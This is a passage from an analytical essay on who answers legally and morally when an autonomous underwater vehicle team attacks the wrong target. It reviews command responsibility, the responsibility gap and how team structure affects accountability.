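A rule that re-tasking can only narrow a permission would have kept the armed vehicle in the north, if the operator's original permission covered movement as well as engagement. Designers have to decide which permission each change is measured against. Suppose the coordinator restricts the armed vehicle to the western half of its area for an hour, to keep it clear of a searcher. If each change must stay within the previous permission, only a human can lift the restriction, and after a day of small restrictions the vehicle can do almost nothing. If each change must only stay within the operator's original permission, the coordinator can lift its own restriction. This version restricts the team much less and protects the operator's limits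 equally well, though the team still cannot use an opportunity outside those limits, however obvious it looks.

Under a default of no engagement, the team never uses its weapon unless a human responds. Sparrow and Lucas set out an argument that supports this default. The law of naval warfare requires attackers to take all feasible measures to check what they are attacking, and what is feasible depends partly on the risk to the attackers. An uncrewed vehicle risks no crew, so it may have to do more than a crewed submarine would, such as releasing sensor buoys, using active sonar, surfacing for a better look, or even waiting for a person's authorisation. In its strongest form, the argument implies that fully autonomous attacks are unethical.

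They reply that the vehicle is itself valuable, so a measure that would probably destroy it may not be feasible, and that losing it could endanger friendly forces who depend on it. The second reply has some force for a team protecting a convoy, but very little for six vehicles searching a rectangular area far from anyone, where waiting usually means a missed opportunity rather than a death.

This default still sacrifices more military effectiveness than any other. The team loses every target it finds while out of contact, which may be most of them. An adversary who learns of the rule can prevent the team from attacking by jamming its link.

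A softer rule would let a vehicle use its weapon only against targets that are themselves firing, which would avoid most attacks on neutral ships. Sparrow and Lucas accept that this would make the vehicle much less useful for strikes or for keeping an enemy out of an area. Another option is for the vehicle to ask a human only when the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a set threshold. They object that estimating this risk may be no easier than recognising the target. In the earlier example of 200 objects, most of the target labels were wrong. If the designers mistook the software's 90 per cent recognition rate for the chance that a label is correct, the software would calculate the risk of error as 10 per cent when it was really about 85, and could fail to ask.

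## Who answers for the result under each structure

Suppose the object drifts north across the line and the armed vehicle fires on it. The object turns out to be a civilian research submersible from a neutral country, and the three scientists on board die. An armed conflict is under way, so the laws of war apply. The navy learns of the attack when the team regains contact, and an inquiry must establish who answers for it.

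### Four ways to answer for an attack

Answering for the deaths can mean several things, and each depends on different findings.

| Form | Who answers | What an inquiry has to find | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | A person | A crime, usually one that the person committed with intent or knowledge | Prison |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A breach of duty or a serious lapse of judgement | A reprimand or the loss of a command |
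| State responsibility | A state | Conduct that counts as the state's own and breaks an international obligation | A duty to stop and to repair the harm |
| Moral blame | A person, or arguably an institution | Enough control and knowledge to make blame fair | Censure, apology, an explanation to the families |

One event can lead to some of these without the others. In January 2005 the US submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain that was not on the chart its crew was using, and one sailor died. The navy relieved the captain of command and reprimanded him, but no court tried him. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States later paid compensation to the families without accepting legal responsibility, and nobody stood trial. Human crews also cause deaths for which nobody goes to prison,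 so it would be unfair to hold vehicle teams to a stricter standard.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), takes its three elements from the Čelebići case at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia:

1. The superior had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes.
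2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit the crimes or had already done so.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the subordinates.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, expects more of military commanders than the Yugoslavia tribunal did. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that the tribunal required that the commander had some information that would have alerted them, whereas the Rome Statute's "should have known" standard obliges the commander to look for it. If nobody ever tested how often the searchers' software mislabels civilian craft, the commander could argue under the tribunal's standard that there was no warning, but a court applying the Rome Statute could find that the commander should have asked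 for the test.

All three elements assume human subordinates. The doctrine requires a crime, and a machine has no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias consider whether software could have the required knowledge, since it can register a fact and predict a result, but they prefer to read "crime" as a wrongful act, whoever or whatever commits it. On their account, a commander who lets a soldier kill civilians is liable even if the soldier is too mentally impaired to be guilty, and a machine is in a similar position to that soldier.

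That reading works best when a weapon attacks something it was plainly wrong to attack. But the armed vehicle attacked an object that its software had labelled a lawful target. If a human torpedo officer had made the same honest mistake after careful checks, there might have been no wrongful act for the commander to prevent. Whether the attack was wrongful then depends largely on whether people took the precautions available to them, so the inquiry examines the commander's own conduct without having to find the machine guilty.

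Control is a harder problem for a team out of contact. Ford notes that courts have applied the doctrine to whole units without identifying individual soldiers, so "subordinate" could perhaps include a thing. But effective control means being able to prevent or punish, and he thinks a system that might not obey would break the relationship between commander and subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that software that acts unexpectedly is still carrying out its order and has only processed the information differently. They exclude only a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside its commander's framework. By that test, the team in hour 9 was still under command, because it was pursuing the approved goal, though by means nobody had chosen.

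Buchan and Tsagourias's closest parallel to a submerged team is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges from inside a network with no outside connection. Its operators could not reach it once it was in place. Buchan and Tsagourias say that control in such cases is questionable and must be proved each time. Judges at the International Criminal Court have required that a commander had control at least when the crimes were about to happen. The commander of a submerged team could change anything about the mission in hour 0 but could no longer change it in hour 9. A strict reading of the court's requirement would therefore reduce a commander's liability just because the team had travelled out of reach.

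Buchan and Tsagourias avoid this result by placing the fault in the decision to launch. They write that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon that is untested, cannot be reliably predicted or is outside the commander's control. Taken literally, this would make it unreasonable to launch any armed team expected to lose contact, which goes further than the US directive or the Geneva text. A court might accept less, such as proof that the commander tested the team and set tight limits on it before launch.

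Nobody can punish an underwater vehicle, but the Rome Statute also lets commanders "repress" crimes. Judges have read that word to include restraint, and Buchan and Tsagourias would apply it to withdrawing a weapon or having its software corrected. This suits an underwater team well because the commander regains control when the vehicles surface. Sending them out again without changes would be a new failure by the commander.

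On a three-week mission, the officer who launched the vehicle may leave in week one and the vehicle may attack in week three. By then the first officer no longer has command, and the replacement has never had a working link to the vehicle. International courts have generally refused to convict commanders over crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a new commander should at least have a duty to deal with past crimes, but the case law is against them.

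### Other routes to a conviction

Prosecutors could charge someone with the killing directly, but they would have to show that the person caused the deaths. Ford illustrates how a delay makes this harder. An operator who launches a missile that destroys a civilian airliner ten seconds later has clearly caused the deaths. If someone activates a weapon in January and it picks out an airliner in April, whether that person caused the deaths depends on how well the weapon could tell civilian from military aircraft, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in similar conditions. The nine hours in the six-vehicle mission are much closer to ten seconds than to three months, but the armed vehicle's approach adds a step that nobody ordered.

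Prosecutors would also have to prove what the person knew. Ford thinks a commander's gross negligence, meaning conduct blatantly at odds with accepted standards, could be enough. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the International Criminal Court is more demanding: it does not accept recklessness in place of intent, and it requires near certainty that the result will follow. A commander who knowingly took a one-in-five risk of hitting a civilian craft would probably not be convicted there as a direct perpetrator.

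Ford suggests that officers might also be charged as co-perpetrators if they jointly plan to use a weapon that they know cannot reliably distinguish civilians in that environment, because they would have known the risk and accepted it. He relies on a 2007 decision in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the 2012 judgment in the same case as excluding recklessness, so this route looks narrower than Ford's account implies.

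A conviction for aiding a crime requires proof that the helper knew about it, and one for joint criminal enterprise requires a shared criminal purpose. Neither charge fits people who wanted a lawful mission. The people who built the vehicles are even less likely to be convicted, because war crimes require an armed conflict and engineers often finish their work in peacetime. Ford reports that the legal scholars McFarland and McCormack found no international war crimes case in which anyone was convicted for acts before a conflict began. That would protect even an engineer who deliberately designed a weapon to commit war crimes, which looks like a defect in the law.

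### Building human control on command

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine as a standard for designing weapons. His *Command Responsibility* (2021) defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders plan, train, set limits and investigate, but they do not control each shot a soldier fires. Miller would require a weapon to allow them the same kind of control. They would have to be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

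Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light and set up roadblocks. Similarly, the commander in the six-vehicle mission could have kept the armed vehicle away from known research sites.

Miller also says that if a weapon relies on human supervision, its commander may need to decide beforehand what it does when the link fails. The weapon may continue if the attack would be lawful without supervision, and otherwise it must stop attacking. The six-vehicle plan met Miller's minimum by setting an area, a time limit and a class of target, but it gave no instruction for a failed link, even though the team was very likely to lose contact. This is probably the clearest fault the inquiry would find in the commander's conduct.

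Miller accepts that some accidents will leave nobody liable. A satellite-guided bomb can stray because of an error that nobody could have foreseen, and the commander who reasonably trusted it has probably broken no law. The commander must then have the accident investigated and act on the findings, so the same excuse will not work a second time. Miller adds that investigators will need software that lets them understand why it acted as it did.

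Whether an accident is the first of its kind depends on how broadly people describe it. The armed vehicle might end up beside the wrong object twice, once because the object lay 300 metres further west than expected and once because a searcher's battery ran low. If each accident is described by its specific cause, both are first accidents, and a team that rearranges itself can produce many more. If investigators instead conclude that the allocation rule can put the armed vehicle next to an unconfirmed object, the first accident is a warning of all the others. Miller's proposal depends on the broader description, but an officer who wants to keep using the team has a motive to prefer the narrow one.

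### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the trouble lies deeper than the wording of any doctrine. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues as follows:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
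3. For some results of such machines, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias starts with a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is to blame and society shares the loss. In his next version, the vehicle has learned from its own experience which ground is safe, but it still falls into a hole. No command from the technician caused the loss, and the programmer can say that the program worked correctly and that the vehicle made the fatal choice based on what it learned after landing.

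An underwater team faces delays like the Mars vehicle's, but the second premise applies to it only partly. The auction in the peer-to-peer team does not learn, and its result was hard to foresee only because nobody in port knew where the object would be. That kind of uncertainty is familiar from sea mines and long-range torpedoes. The premise applies better to vehicles whose software keeps learning at sea. The Mars example also involves only the loss of a machine, and it is much harder to accept that nobody answers for three deaths.

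Robert Sparrow, who later wrote about armed submersibles with Lucas, used the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, especially each civilian death, and that the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He argues that when a weapon is autonomous enough, none of the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, so using it is unethical. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's reason for excluding the officer, which is that we would sometimes blame officers for actions "over which they had no control".

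Sparrow's example is a machine that bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. The six-vehicle team is closer to weapons that merely find their own way to a target, which he says raise no new ethical questions. His remarks on landmines are more troubling for the team. When a mine kills a civilian, he writes, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding who dies. Likewise, nobody in the six-vehicle mission decided that this particular object should be attacked.

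#### The person who launches accepts the risk

One reply is that people can answer for a result they do not control. Someone who sends a lorry downhill without testing its brakes cannot control where it ends up, but can fairly be blamed for sending it. By the same reasoning, the commander answers for launching a team that might attack the wrong object.

This seems right for moral blame and discipline, provided the blame matches the risk the person took. Criminal law requires more. According to Ford, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough.

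Blame therefore depends heavily on what the commander knew. In the earlier example of 200 objects, about ten of the twelve target labels were wrong, and a commander who knew that would have no excuse for launching. If engineers had reported only that the software recognises 90 per cent of real targets, the risk would have looked much smaller to everyone on the ship, and much of the blame would shift to whoever passed on the misleading figure. In Miller's view, higher commanders can face discipline for giving a subordinate an inaccurate assessment of a weapon's reliability, but the subordinate may still be liable if the error should have been obvious.

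#### The state remains liable

Ford explains that a state must answer for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The navy's government would therefore be responsible for the armed vehicle's approach even though nobody had approved it. If the approach broke an international obligation, the government would owe the victims' country full reparation.

This reply gives the families a realistic route to compensation, but a reasonable mistake may not break any obligation, so the state could deny that it owes anything. Sparrow also wants an identifiable person to answer for the deaths, which a payment from the state does not provide. The *Vincennes* settlement, for example, compensated the families without holding any individual responsible.

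#### Design can close the gap

Sparrow says that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for the time being. He expects militaries to abandon the requirement because human approval slows the weapon down. A team out of contact could meet the requirement only by giving up the attack.

Designers could also close the gap less drastically by settling before launch which person decides what. If a team may engage only one object, chosen by a named officer, there is no doubt about who selected it. But an officer who signs for a rule without the time, information or power to change it is responsible only on paper. The signature makes the officer easier to blame without providing the control that Matthias's first premise requires.

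### What the war in Ukraine adds

The most recent legal analysis is the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published in July by the law-of-war institute at West Point, the US military academy. Its writer, Burak Oktenli, argues that the law already covers drone swarms and that responsibility depends on how a swarm combines its members' readings into one action. He sees three patterns in Ukraine:

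- Each drone engages only when its own targeting threshold is met. People confirm the targets and the confirmations are on record, so responsibility is fairly easy to trace.
- The operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. No single drone's behaviour shows whether the group respected the law, and responsibility spreads across the whole operation.
- One drone leads and the others follow. The decision is easy to locate, but anyone who misleads the leader misleads all of them.

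The lead-drone pattern closely matches a leader-follower team. The group pattern only resembles a peer-to-peer team, because it concerns what counts as success, while an allocation rule decides which vehicle does what. In the six-vehicle mission, investigators would know which vehicle fired but would have trouble explaining why it was there. None of the patterns has the several levels of a hierarchical team.

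Oktenli's main point, which also applies to underwater vehicles, is that designers settle where a human decision sits in a swarm long before anyone uses it. If the design never required such a decision, a commander cannot find one later. He therefore wants lawyers to examine the combining rule in the weapon review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. He also warns that a tamper-proof record cannot show whether the sensor readings were correct. Six matching tables of bids, for example, would not reveal that the searcher's label was wrong.

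Responsibility is clearest when people confirm targets, but that structure transfers worst to underwater teams because a submerged team usually cannot reach those people. In Ukraine, jamming can cut a link that a drone operator expected to have, whereas planners of underwater missions know before launch that the link will often fail. A commander can therefore hardly claim to be surprised by lost contact, which makes the lack of an instruction for it in the six-vehicle plan harder to excuse than it would be for a drone pilot.

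The evidence from Ukraine about swarms is also limited. Oktenli opens with Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, which used roughly 100 drones, but notes that individual pilots reportedly flew them. He draws his patterns from analysts' descriptions and cites no court or inquiry that has tested those patterns.

### Following the inquiry through the team

Some findings would be the same under every structure. If the searcher's 60 per cent estimate was accurate, four in ten such labels will be wrong, so the software may have worked exactly as specified. According to Matthias, people traditionally blame the maker when a machine departs from its specification and the operator when it does not, which would suggest the maker is not to blame here.

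The more serious fault is that nobody set a minimum confidence for using the weapon. The maker could have built one in, the legal reviewer could have made it a condition, the operator could have put it in the plan, and the commander could have refused to launch without it. Each may have assumed that someone else had done so. Under Miller's approach, that assumption doesn't excuse the commander, who must understand a weapon's limits before using it. The operator is also the commander's human subordinate, so command responsibility applies as usual if, for example, the operator knowingly loaded an unlawful class of target.

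The other questions depend on how the team was organised:

| Person | Leader-follower | Hierarchical | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander who ordered the mission | Why could the coordinator send the armed vehicle south? | Did the commander know that reports lose detail between levels? | Did the commander see the scores or only the name of the method? |
| Operator who approved the plan | Did the operator check the coordinator's list of permitted tasks? | Did every level carry the plan's limits? | Did the operator simulate the auction before launch? |
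| Author of the allocation rule | Why was 60 per cent enough to move a weapon? | Why did the summary have no field for confidence? | Why could the armed vehicle bid for second looks? |
| Legal reviewer | Did the review include the coordinator? | Did it include the messages between levels? | Did it include the rule and all six vehicles? |
| Maker | Did the coordinator follow its specification? | Did anyone test the levels together? | Did the vehicles apply the rule correctly? |

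The reviewer and the maker face the least risk of criminal conviction. Article 36 places the duty to review weapons on the state, as Cherry and Johnson explain in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), and reviewers examine the purpose or range of circumstances for which a weapon was designed. A reviewer who studied only the armed vehicle could say that the other vehicles were outside the task, but might be disciplined if that choice was careless. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon from command responsibility, although victims' families could still sue under domestic law.

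#### A leader makes the decision easier to find

In the leader-follower team, the coordinator's log contains one order that sent the armed vehicle to a cell near the object. Investigators can trace that order back to the list of tasks the coordinator may assign, and then to whoever approved the list.

A clear log from the leader vehicle saves investigators time, but having a leader does not make anyone more accountable. Suppose two navies use identical coordinators, but an officer in the first went through the task list and signed it, while the second left the supplier's default list in place unread. Their logs would show the same order, but only the first navy would have an officer who chose to allow it. An inquiry into the second would have to ask who should have read the list, which may be much harder to settle. A clear log could even do harm if investigators stop at the finding that "the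 coordinator ordered it".

#### A hierarchy of vehicles has no officers in it

In the hierarchical team, the section leader reported an object of the approved class and left out the 60 per cent. In a crewed force, investigators could ask a petty officer why they reported a possible target as a definite one, and the navy could discipline that person. In the vehicle team, investigators would have to ask whoever approved the message format, perhaps years earlier and only to save space. If two companies built the two levels, each may be able to prove that its vehicle met its specification.

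Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem of responsibility. Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines who are free to choose how to carry out their commander's intent. Both arguments are persuasive about the people above the team but don't extend to the levels inside it, because a vehicle, unlike a Marine, can't refuse an unlawful order or stand trial for obeying one. Making one vehicle a section leader adds another place where information can be lost without adding anyone who answers for the loss. A navy would have to make a particular officer answerable for what passes between the levels.

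#### Peer-to-peer allocation can move responsibility or scatter it

In the peer-to-peer team, the armed vehicle went south because it won the bidding for a second look. No vehicle gave an order, and none of the six can be responsible for the result. The bids followed from scores and permissions that people wrote. Whoever approved those scores and permissions is responsible, if that person understood them and could have changed them.

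If simulations before launch showed that the armed vehicle would often take the second look, and the commander approved the rule anyway, then the commander foresaw the approach and could have banned it. That commander is easier to hold to account than one whose coordinator worked from an unread list.

Suppose that one engineer wrote the auction, another chose the scores, a contractor tested it with unarmed vehicles, and the operator loaded it as a standard package. Each made a defensible choice, but none of them checked how likely the armed vehicle was to win the auction for a second look. Responsibility is then divided among them, and discipline or a criminal charge against any one of them would probably fail.

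Criminal responsibility does not always fall on the person who gave the approval. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a programmer could count as a commander in exceptional cases, when the programmer controls how a weapon behaves during an operation and the commander relies on that work without question. An engineer who adjusts the scores for this mission might qualify. An official who approved the auction for general use years earlier would not, so command responsibility might not cover the person who made the most important choice. A navy can reduce that risk by requiring the mission commander to approve the scores before each launch, after seeing the simulation results and with enough time to reject them.
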